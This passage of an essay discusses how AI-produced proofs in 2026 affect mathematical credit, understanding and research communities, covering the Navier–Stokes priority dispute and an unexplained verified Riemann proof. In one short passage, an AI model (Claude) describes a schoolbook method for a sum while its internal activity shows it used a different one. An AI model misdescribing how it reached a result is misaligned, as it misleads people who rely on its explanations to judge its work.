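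OpenAI's agents finished on 5 September, and the company spoke to Buckmaster the next day. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes two proposals that Buckmaster says he received. One was that he and Alpöge publish their Euler result first and OpenAI follow with Navier–Stokes. The other was that Buckmaster write the paper presenting OpenAI's proof. *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports his allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic, a competitor. The two sides' accounts of these conversations differ. Buckmaster announced the Euler result shortly before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced Navier–Stokes about 12 hours later. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on Euler with a smooth force and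 claims Navier–Stokes for itself.

Buckmaster had been putting his drafts into Codex, so he asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from them. OpenAI first wrote that this was unlikely, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using, and that Bubeck emphatically denied that their work had influenced it. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the method and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But researchers used to protect their priority by keeping drafts private until they were ready, which is harder when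 a possible competitor supplies the software they use to write those drafts.

King proposes giving credit according to causal intellectual contribution. An AI system would deserve substantial credit if it produced the essential new idea or the decisive proof, and the discovery would probably not have happened without it. This works well when only one party is close to an answer, but in a race it can leave nobody with credit, since each party can say that another would have finished soon. Buckmaster and Alpöge might well have reached the result without OpenAI. Pagel reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that in November they posted a stronger result, a singularity with no outside force.

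The credit account suggests another test, which is whose behaviour the credit would change. Praising the model won't make it work harder. It also can't answer for mistakes, which is why Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, denies that such systems can be authors. Credit for the company encourages it to spend more on mathematics (Bubeck put the cost of the computing at several million dollars), and credit for the staff who ran the agents encourages others to learn to run them. Credit for Martínez-Zoroa encourages other doctoral students with unfashionable methods to keep going. This last effect seems the most valuable, because money for computing is easier to find than new methods.

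The priority rule gives the most credit for the final step. Mathematicians partly made up for this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves".

### What happens to everyone else's work

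A rumour that a rival was close to a result used to give little advantage, because catching up took months or years. But OpenAI went from a rumour to a proof in less than a week. Buckmaster and Alpöge had meant to spend longer turning their machine-generated arguments into readable papers, but they published early once word got out. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, saying it "can only be described as AI slop". The priority rule has always encouraged researchers to hurry, but now they risk losing credit if they spend even a few weeks on clear writing.

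People may also stop attempting problems that machines might solve first. Suppose, in the invented example, that a company's agents have a 90% chance of beating everyone to an answer by approach A. A person working on A can then expect credit of at most 0.05. Even if all four researchers worked on B and its chance stayed at 0.35, each could expect almost 0.09, so they would all move to B. That may be a good outcome, because people would be working on what the machines can't do. But if the agents are just as good at B, each researcher's expected credit falls to a tenth of what it was, and a researcher who wants credit should probably look for another problem. By Pagel's count, people solved about three famous open problems in mathematics a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

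People would lose something if they stopped trying to solve problems themselves, even if machines solved every one. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls attempting Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He began with cubes, not knowing that Euler had settled that case two centuries earlier. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed a pattern. He never proved anything about Fermat, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself. A professional who knows that a proof exists could still work on the problem this way, but would earn no priority for it.

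Claiming a result without properly publishing it can stop others from writing it up. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) says he never wrote up his best theorem. He saw how to prove it just before his last invited conference talk, added it as a remark at the bottom of his final slide, and left for a company he had founded. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it. Instead, he thinks he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up", because he already had the credit and only the work remained. An AI system that announces hundreds of theorems could do the same on a much larger scale. Its theorems would at least have proofs, but anyone who made those proofs readable would be explaining someone else's result.

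### Did mathematics pay for the wrong thing?

Bessis thinks the trouble started long before AI. His argument, published in April 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians create value mainly by introducing concepts that let people see and say new things.
2. The profession gives its best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems. Definitions earn nothing, and writing that explains existing mathematics counts against its author.
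3. This was tolerable while people needed good concepts to prove hard theorems, because rewarding the theorem also rewarded the concepts behind it.
4. If machines supply the theorems, mathematicians lose what they were paid for, although much of the value they created lay elsewhere.

He uses his own career as evidence. He wrote a preprint that generalised Garside theory, a small area of algebra. He says its main theorem was easy to prove, and the hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted the preprint to a journal. He then used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that paper appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* and permanently raised his standing. He says that the self who solved the conjecture was a "social parasite" on the earlier self who wrote the definitions, whom he considers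 the better mathematician.

The story can also support a milder conclusion, because other mathematicians did notice the definitions. They cited the unpublished preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language. Peter Scholze won a Fields Medal in 2018 largely for a new concept, perfectoid spaces. But he had quickly used it to prove things that others had failed to prove, so Bessis could reply that a concept still needs a theorem to get noticed. That requirement is somewhat reasonable, since anyone can invent definitions, and settling an old conjecture is good evidence that a particular one is useful. If AI systems can settle conjectures without useful new definitions, a proof becomes weaker evidence that the concepts in it are useful.

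Whether mathematics gave too much credit for theorems also depends on what mathematicians want. Bessis opens his essay with Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medalists issued a similar declaration, in which they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight (Howlett 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Gowers, also a Fields medalist, declined to sign, partly because he thinks many good mathematicians, including him, want understanding in order to solve problems and not the other way round. For them, theorems were the goal, and AI has taken over part of what they most wanted to do.

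### Changing what earns credit

A natural reply to Bessis is that people made these rules and can change them. A prize committee could honour definitions, or the clearest account of a machine's proof, and a department could hire on the same basis. Some journals have already softened the priority rule. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* began giving researchers six months to submit a study after someone else had published the same finding, on the grounds that a second, independent result is useful confirmation.

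Such rules are harder to write for AI. Six months is a reasonable allowance for a laboratory that was nearly finished. But an AI system might reproduce a published theorem within days, and an editor could not easily tell its proof from one that somebody had worked on for years.

Another proposal is to divide credit more finely. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests recording every human and machine contribution to a discovery and assigning each a fraction of the credit. If the discovery earned money, a program would use the record to pay contributors small royalties. This might have helped Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, if the record showed that OpenAI's agents had opened their papers. It would help less with ideas that a model absorbed in training. A record also can't settle how much each contribution mattered. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving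 Navier–Stokes, and someone would still have to decide what share of the credit one dissertation from 2021 deserves.

Mathematicians could instead give less credit for work that relies on AI, or set up prizes for work done without it. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which presents AI-assisted proofs in one branch of analysis, warns that researchers who expect less credit may hide their use of AI, especially early in their careers, or avoid using it on their most promising ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that nobody can enforce such rules. A company can hide a statistical watermark in the wording its model produces, but anyone can restate a theorem in different words.

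Rewarding concepts and explanations avoids the need to detect AI, but they are much harder to judge than theorems. A committee can establish that someone proved a conjecture, and often who did it first. Finding out whether a definition was good may take twenty years, which is too long for a young mathematician who needs a job. AI systems can also write definitions and explanations, so a new prize for these might soon have the same problem as the old ones.

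No committee controls most of the credit in science. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that exposition is "work for second-rate minds", and people who agree with him won't admire it more because there is a new prize for it. A university can change its hiring criteria in a year, but it will still ask outside experts for letters about each candidate, and those experts will praise whatever they admire.

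## Has science gained anything if nobody understands the result?

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard doesn't need a calculator to know that 131 times 137 isn't four million, because two odd numbers never multiply to an even one. He gave this example in an interview with Fortune (2026), describing understanding as making a result "fit in your brain", to the point where you can rebuild it from the underlying idea. On the understanding account, research has to give people roughly this kind of understanding, so the Riemann proof had achieved little when Lean's kernel accepted it. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said afterwards, as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*.

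### Thurston's two fields

The understanding account owes most to William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston thought mathematicians were mistaken to picture their work as starting from definitions and axioms and looking for a logical path to each theorem. He preferred to ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He gave the example of a beginner with a computer who prints out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then finds that he didn't really want them. Similarly, he thought the computer proof of the four-colour theorem caused controversy because people wanted a proof they could understand, even though few doubted the computer's answer.

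Thurston used the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes, to show how much a formal definition leaves out. People can think of the derivative as a speed at an instant, the slope of a tangent, a rule for manipulating symbols, or the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. He listed seven such ways of thinking and said the list need never stop. Someone who thinks of straight-line approximations can see almost at once that the square root of 101 is about 10.05, while someone who knows only the rule for symbols may not. Thurston warned that the differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear when people translate them into precise definitions.

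Thurston's best evidence was what happened to two fields he worked in. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He published the important ones in the usual formidable style. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston believed that plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

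When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he tried to pass on how he thought. Every couple of months he sent notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. This account rests on his own recollections, and the two fields differed in other ways. But if one fast mathematician could lead others to leave a field by proving theorems in a style few could follow, AI systems could do the same to many fields.

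Thurston was also defending himself in the essay. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, people who quote it often forget that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. He had never fully published one of his most important proofs. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising", meaning whether readers can rely on published claims. The Riemann proof gives Jaffe and Quinn the reliability they wanted, but so far it offers almost nothing Thurston asked for. In 1994 he considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he thought the effort to produce them worthwhile.

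### Knowing that, and understanding why

A person can know something just because a reliable source told them, but to understand it they have to grasp it for themselves. The computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni rely on this distinction in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). They agree with the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that science progresses when people can correctly explain or predict more of the world, rather than when they accumulate knowledge.

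Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory, and have enough skill with that theory to see roughly what will happen without calculating. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can makes the molecules hit its walls harder, so the pressure rises. They can also work out what would happen if the can had a hole in it, which someone who has only read that hot cans burst can't do.

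Catherine Elgin describes understanding as a grasp of how a whole body of ideas fits together, which can include useful falsehoods. The simplest theory of gases treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the theory still helps people understand why pressure rises with temperature. Unlike knowledge, which must be true, understanding comes in degrees and can tolerate some inaccuracy, so a wrong but illuminating theory may increase it. A correct proof may add nothing to people's understanding if nobody can follow it.

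### From a proof to a textbook

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asks in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) what mathematicians should want if AI can do a good share of their research. The essay, dated August 2026, grew out of a lecture he had given the month before. He lists seven goals, and says the list is incomplete:

- solving open problems
- developing new theories and techniques
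- understanding the world
- sustaining a community of mathematicians
- training the next generation
- adding to a shared body of knowledge
- creating works of lasting beauty

These goals used to advance together. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique. Other mathematicians took up the technique, taught it to students and wrote textbooks about it, and eventually someone found a use for it elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore judge progress by counting solved problems, without stating the other goals.

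Tao expects this to fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, the scores will probably rise faster than the pupils' knowledge. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem, partly because generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, and partly because AI companies profit from achievements they can announce. His first reason applies more to written explanations than to formal proofs, because a kernel rejects a proof that only looks satisfactory. But even a valid proof may advance only one of the seven goals.

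He then tries to say what mathematicians want from problem solving, and has to revise the answer four times. This gives him five stages:

1. **Generating a proof.** If this were the only goal, a flood of wrong proofs would count as success. Mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. **Verifying it.** Lean can now do this for many proofs, but people may be left with a correct proof that none of them can explain.
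3. **Communicating it.** A readable account has to tell other mathematicians what is new and how it relates to earlier work.
4. **Getting it digested and accepted.** Other mathematicians have to work through the result and start using it. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they can't do this stage for everyone else.
5. **Absorbing it into the standard theory.** Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to its neighbours and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Eventually it reaches the textbooks.

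Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. If AI speeds up only the early stages, results will pile up at the later ones, a problem he calls "proof indigestion". He warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain, and three months later Alpöge released one.

Tao also thinks that prose can be too polished. When a human author has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Readers then know where to slow down. AI prose can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so the text is "easy to read and hard to learn from". He also finds that AI systems often write too much about trivial points and too little about the new idea.

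When he was young, Terence Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later looked forward to reading them. But Tao is an unusual reader, and William Thurston's difficult papers on foliations drove people away. Difficulty probably doesn't help by itself. Readers benefit from knowing which steps are difficult, and an author could tell them. An AI system could too, if it can judge what a human reader will find hard. It may not be good at this, since its own proofs often take a different route. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and finds that they were more likely to differ where the proofs were more complex.

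Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear talk on it to experts. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge might well have failed this test, since he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. The rule makes sense for journal publication. If it also applied to posting the files online, nobody else could have started working to understand the proof.

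### The word "proof"

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao. In an article of December 2026, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they put the word itself in quotation marks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true.
2. Such a proof gives people a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it themselves.
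3. It can do this only if it is intelligible, so that people can follow it, and shareable, so that experts can pass its ideas to each other.
4. Mathematicians have long treated a complete formal proof as the ideal. The flood of AI-generated formal proofs that people can't follow is a reason to choose a different ideal.

Alpöge plainly has a proof under an older definition. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and the statement that A implies the new one. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to follow the list.

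The two sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true, that the kernels checked every step, and that nobody can yet explain why the argument works. They disagree only about whether to call the Lean files a proof. This matters because mathematicians give prizes and jobs for proofs, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem couldn't check Wiles's proof even with years of effort, so they trust number theorists. Someone who reruns the Riemann files has to trust computers and a few programs instead. The real difference is that some people can follow Wiles's argument, while nobody can follow the Riemann proof yet. If someone extracted its main ideas next year, it would become a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense, even though the original files would be unchanged. It seems simpler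 to say that Alpöge has a proof that mathematicians haven't understood yet.

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson set aside the dispute about the word and ask what makes a proof valuable to people who want to know things. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for that value. Wiles's 1993 argument for Fermat's Last Theorem might be an example of why it isn't necessary, since the argument had a gap but still contained most of the ideas that made the proof important.

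### Writing as evidence that somebody understands

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 a journal asked one of the two mathematicians for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. While reading it, he began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A note at the end disclosed AI assistance but not its extent. The paper unsettled him, though he didn't object to using AI and had no particular doubts about the result.

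Hadari and Koberda explain this by saying that a mathematical paper used to be evidence that its author understood its mathematics. This differs from the competence account because the reader wants to know that somebody grasps the argument and could answer a question about it, rather than whether to hire anyone. If a person and an AI system wrote identical papers, only the person's would give a reader much reason to think that somebody understands the mathematics.

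Hadari and Koberda add that this evidence was never conclusive. A person can write a paper by carefully manipulating symbols without seeing why the result matters, and can also come to understand an AI-generated result deeply by studying it. Many of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 contain sophisticated explanations, but the people who released them didn't necessarily understand those explanations. Like Requarth, Hadari and Koberda think that authors partly come to understand their results by writing them up, so leaving the writing to AI may reduce the authors' understanding as well as remove the evidence of it.

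A paper could instead state whether anyone understands the result. Heidari and Mohseni suggest calling a finding *verified* if someone has checked it by methods the field accepts, and *understood* if people can also explain, defend and challenge it. Authors would have to say which kind they are reporting, and whether their argument relies on anything that nobody understands. A false claim to understand a result is easier to expose than hidden use of AI, because a referee can question the author.

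### Results that work anyway

Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). An extra day can give people enough time to leave the coast, even if nobody can explain how the model reached its forecast. The same month, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. A laboratory can use the designs that bind without knowing why the model produced them.

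Doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understood. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder.

Mathematicians can also use a theorem before they understand its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test of whether a number is prime, but its answers were certain only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's files prove that form too, so the answers are now certain. The practical gain is small because other reliable tests already existed. But number theorists had proved many theorems on the same assumption, and those theorems no longer depend on it.

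So research can succeed in some ways without anyone understanding the result. Defenders of the understanding account have to make a weaker claim, such as Heidari and Mohseni's that a verified result is only "potential" progress in understanding. That seems right, though the result can be useful before anyone understands it.

People could test the results in all of these examples, which limits the case for doing without understanding. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, a laboratory can test each protein, and lithium went through clinical trials. A track record is also less reassuring when conditions change. If a storm behaves unlike any in the model's training data, forecasters need to know enough physics to suspect that the forecast is wrong.

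### If AI explains as well as proves

AI can produce proofs that people understand. In 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a Paul Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. Physics World reports that they had all started from Erdős's probabilistic framing, while the AI model found a different route to a proof of less than a page. People compared the proof to what Erdős called "proofs from The Book", the most elegant ones possible.

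The Riemann proof may simply need more work. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that AI will find it much harder to explain formal proofs than to produce them, because an explanation has to suit a particular audience. But AI may have an advantage over papers, because it could explain a proof to every reader in conversation. Thurston noticed that an expert can often explain a theorem to a colleague in minutes, while a talk takes an hour and a paper takes hours or days to read. In conversation, people can draw pictures, interrupt, and spend their time on whatever is confusing them.

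But readers might only think they had understood. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett gave this warning in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe three illusions:

- People may think they understand something more deeply than they do. For example, a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon accurately may believe that she can explain it.
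- Scientists may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They may think that AI has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's, when it reflects its training data and developers.

Messeri and Crockett feared that science would "produce more but understand less". Much of their evidence predates chatbots. In one study, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, even though they had received no explanation.

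Later experiments mostly support the first part of the warning. WBUR (2026) describes one in which people answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admissions test. Those who used AI scored about three points higher than those who didn't, but overestimated their scores by about four. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how AI models would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the models' explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, also found that chatbot explanations made people overestimate their understanding.

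*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing the explanations for an AI model's answers were, the worse people became at noticing wrong answers. People found the answers easiest to understand when the explanations had been written separately to support them, with no connection to how the model had reached its answers.

None of these experiments followed scientists who spent months on a problem in their own field, and experts may be harder to fool. In mathematics, a kernel also removes the danger that a fluent explanation will persuade people of a false theorem, though they may still mistakenly think they understand a true one. They can test their understanding by applying the idea to a slightly different problem, or by giving Tao's talk and taking questions.

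### Leaving the understanding to machines

Science would also carry on if AI systems understood the results and used them to find more. It is hard to tell whether current systems understand anything, because they can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which researchers asked Claude how it had done a sum. Claude described the method that children learn at school, but its internal activity showed that it had used a different one. People also misdescribe their own thinking, so this doesn't show that Claude didn't understand addition. But it does mean that a good explanation from an AI system is weaker evidence of how it reached its result than one might expect.

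Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if a machine genuinely understood a result, that wouldn't be enough. They say that science exists to serve human ends, and that people need to understand the world themselves to explain it, predict it and contest claims about it. They accept that scientists have always relied on colleagues' expertise, but a colleague can answer questions and take responsibility for a result, and no person can do either if only an AI system understands it.

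### Why do science if an oracle knows the answers?

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that correctly answers every question but never explains why. It might give the structure of a new protein, or a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture. They think people should use its answers and should still do science, because an indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding", pursued for human ends. By this they mean an understanding that many people share between them, can use to challenge claims, and pass on to the next generation. They give three reasons for wanting it:

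- Understanding is valuable in itself.
- It lets people anticipate, notice and correct failures, including failures of the systems they rely on.
- A society can govern itself only if its members can contest what is being done.

The second reason has little force if the oracle is infallible, since there are no errors to catch. Heidari and Mohseni answer that people would need an independent way to confirm its reliability. That is a good argument about real AI systems, but a clinical trial can provide such a check without anyone understanding how the drug works. People need understanding most when they can't run a trial first, for example when deciding whether to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. They would also need understanding if the oracle stopped working. That is a reason to keep enough people who could continue research without the oracle, but not necessarily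 for people to lead most research.

The third reason supports a human role in choosing the questions. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI system perfectly predicted the result, announcing the prediction wouldn't replace the vote. But people can often decide without understanding the mechanism. A patient who knows the benefits and risks of lithium can decide whether to take it, and a public could make many decisions the same way if the oracle described the consequences accurately.

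The first reason holds even if the oracle is perfect, but it may not persuade a funder who could pay for a cure several years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that works while researchers try to explain it. In an emergency, they would let researchers skip trying to understand the result, if the stakes were exceptional and a democratic process had approved it. They admit that their approach still has a cost, because money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones.

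Their oracle can't explain its answers, though real AI systems partly can. If it could explain everything clearly, people could understand the world by studying its answers, without doing research. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help, but they want people to keep the skills to challenge a result and extend it. Explanations alone may not teach those skills. They cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without having saved much time. If research skills are similar, students would still have to do research to acquire them, even on problems the oracle had already solved, as Gowers did with cubes.

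## How do papers keep a research community working together?

Other researchers can look for mistakes in a published paper, try its method on a new problem, or give it to a student to work through. On the community account, papers exist mainly to let people who may never meet work together in this way, and a result that its author understands perfectly but never exposes to objections is only half finished.

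Publishing also puts obligations on the author. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) says that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If an earlier paper explained an important idea badly, the next author to publish on the subject has a duty to explain it better. Huiberts thinks OpenAI ignored these duties in October 2026, when it spread 372 results over 719 files without properly crediting other people's ideas.

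### Why criticism matters

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem because of what other people do with its proof, not because of the written proof alone. Colleagues question the proof and look for holes, teachers simplify it, and other mathematicians use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake is likely to cause trouble. The three gave the example of two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted only after a third group found another proof, which supported the Americans.

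De Millo, Lipton and Perlis used this argument against a plan to prove computer programs correct. They thought such proofs would be so long and tedious that nobody would discuss or reuse them, so nobody would have good reason to trust them. The Riemann proof counts against this, because people trusted it within a day although nobody had read it. As Fukui puts it, the three were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about "where the social process would end up". People had spent years using and criticising Lean's kernel and its library's definitions, so they didn't have to do the same for every proof. But checking a proof with a kernel doesn't simplify it, teach it to anyone or find another use for it, so that part of the 1979 argument still holds.

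Most sciences have no kernel to check their results, so they depend more on criticism. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that people rarely notice assumptions shared by everyone around them. One of her examples is the chipped stones that anthropologists find at early human sites. Those who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools. Others, who started from women's gathering of food, took them for tools to dig up and prepare plants. The stones fit both accounts, so exposing either assumption took someone who didn't share it, rather than closer study of the stones.

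Longino concludes that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and that a community has more of it the better it handles criticism. She sets four conditions:

- Researchers have recognised places to criticise each other, such as journals and conferences.
- They change their views in response to good criticism.
- Authors and critics share some public standards.
- Qualified people get an equal hearing, whatever their status.

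Critics can attack an AI-generated paper in the same journals as any other. It is harder to ensure that somebody answers the objections and corrects the paper. Schuklenk's guarantor could do this, but only if they understand the paper well enough to tell whether an objection is right.

AI systems can also supply criticism. Peiris (2026), in *Large language models are not the problem*, describes using Claude to look for gaps in her reasoning before she takes an argument to her collaborators. This may help most for researchers who have few colleagues to ask. But in Longino's view, critics are useful because they have different assumptions, and if authors and referees all consult the same two or three models, they may agree only because they used the same models.

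### Showing others where to build

In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026), the mathematician Charles-Albert Lehalle proposes what a paper should give its community once correct proofs are easy to produce. He wants authors to declare their choice of problem and the angle from which they approach it, which he calls the intension, a term from logic. He also wants them to set out the chain of reasoning so that readers can see its weak and strong links. A weak link is a step that stops the result from being stronger, often because it assumes more than it needs to. A strong link is a step that people could reuse in other proofs. Lehalle would leave the detailed argument for each step to references, computations or Lean.

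He uses Pythagoras' theorem as an example. If a right-angled triangle has short sides a and b and longest side c, then a² + b² = c². One proof uses similar triangles:

1. Draw a line from the right angle that meets the longest side at a right angle and divides it into lengths d and e. This makes two smaller triangles, each with the same angles as the original.
2. Triangles with the same angles have sides in the same proportions, so a/c = d/a and b/c = e/b. This gives a² = cd and b² = ce.
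3. Add the two equations: a² + b² = c(d + e) = c².

Another proof uses areas. Four copies of the triangle fit in the corners of a square with sides of length a + b, leaving a tilted square with sides of length c uncovered. Sliding the triangles together into two rectangles leaves two uncovered squares instead, with sides of length a and b. The uncovered area hasn't changed, so a² + b² = c².

Lean would accept either proof, but they lead to different further work. The proportions in the first also give a way to construct square roots with a ruler and compass. The second raises the question of which shapes people can cut up and reassemble into which others.

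Separating the steps of the first proof also shows where its assumptions matter. Step 3 is only algebra, but steps 1 and 2 rely on the surface being flat, where the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Someone who wants a version of the theorem for a sphere can see which steps to replace.

Lehalle's evidence that referees care about how an argument is presented comes from his own papers. In one case they discussed whether to split the theory and its application into two papers, and in another whether to write the argument in terms of probability or differential equations. Nobody questioned the proofs. He thinks the effort of building a chain of reasoning used to give some assurance that the author had thought hard about the problem. With AI, an author can state a theorem, ask for any valid proof, and receive the weakest one possible without anyone noticing. He wants editors to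 require a description of the links in the reasoning, and referees to check that nobody could easily improve the weak ones.

This is a sensible request, and a referee who no longer has to check every step would have time for it. Lehalle also tries to define his two ideas mathematically. His definition of the chain is more convincing than his definition of the intension, because software can list the assumptions behind each step. He defines the intension roughly as the proof itself together with the concepts it uses, ignoring trivial differences such as the order of two independent steps. This can distinguish the two proofs of Pythagoras, but it leaves out why anyone should care about the theorem.

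Lehalle also doubts that AI could produce a whole paper by itself, since the systems that solved famous problems got them from mathematicians. He says that even if a system looked for its own problems, the intention would belong to the people who designed and ran it, which makes his claim true almost by definition. The AI Scientist, for instance, generated the idea for its workshop paper, but by his reasoning the intention was still human. Whether anyone wants to take up a problem seems to matter more to the community than who or what thought of it.

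### What students learn from ordinary papers

A research community also has to train its next members, and students learn much of the work by producing papers. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, from February 2026, the astrophysicist David Hogg rejects both unrestricted use of language models in his field and a ban on them. With unrestricted use, a student might finish a doctorate without learning to do research, while a ban would deny students even harmless help with code.

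Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, replied to Hogg and others in *Nature Astronomy* in April. One worry she addresses is that AI models will make "data science astrophysicists" redundant, because they can design an analysis, run it and draft the paper. Peiris answers that if a system with no understanding of physics can replicate someone's contribution, the contribution was already too thin. Astrophysicists were already publishing papers that ran an existing analysis on new data or added a few parameters to a model.

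Peiris blames the way science rewards people. A senior researcher with a large grant has reason to recruit many students, because they produce more papers, which help win the next grant. But nobody can supervise that many students closely, so students learn to carry out analyses without learning to choose problems. Peiris thinks the hardest part of science is working out which problems are important and which papers not to write. She would let researchers use AI if they disclose it and can explain and defend every analysis, and she wants hiring committees to give less weight to the number of papers.

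Peiris is persuasive about where thin papers came from, but she also accepts that scientists often develop intuition by doing routine work, so a dull paper can be good training. A student who runs a standard analysis on new data may learn to recognise a faulty measurement, even if nobody needs the result. If AI runs the analysis, the field gets the same thin paper and the student learns much less. Peiris's account of the incentives also suggests that supervisors who recruited students mainly to produce papers might stop recruiting them, which would be worse.

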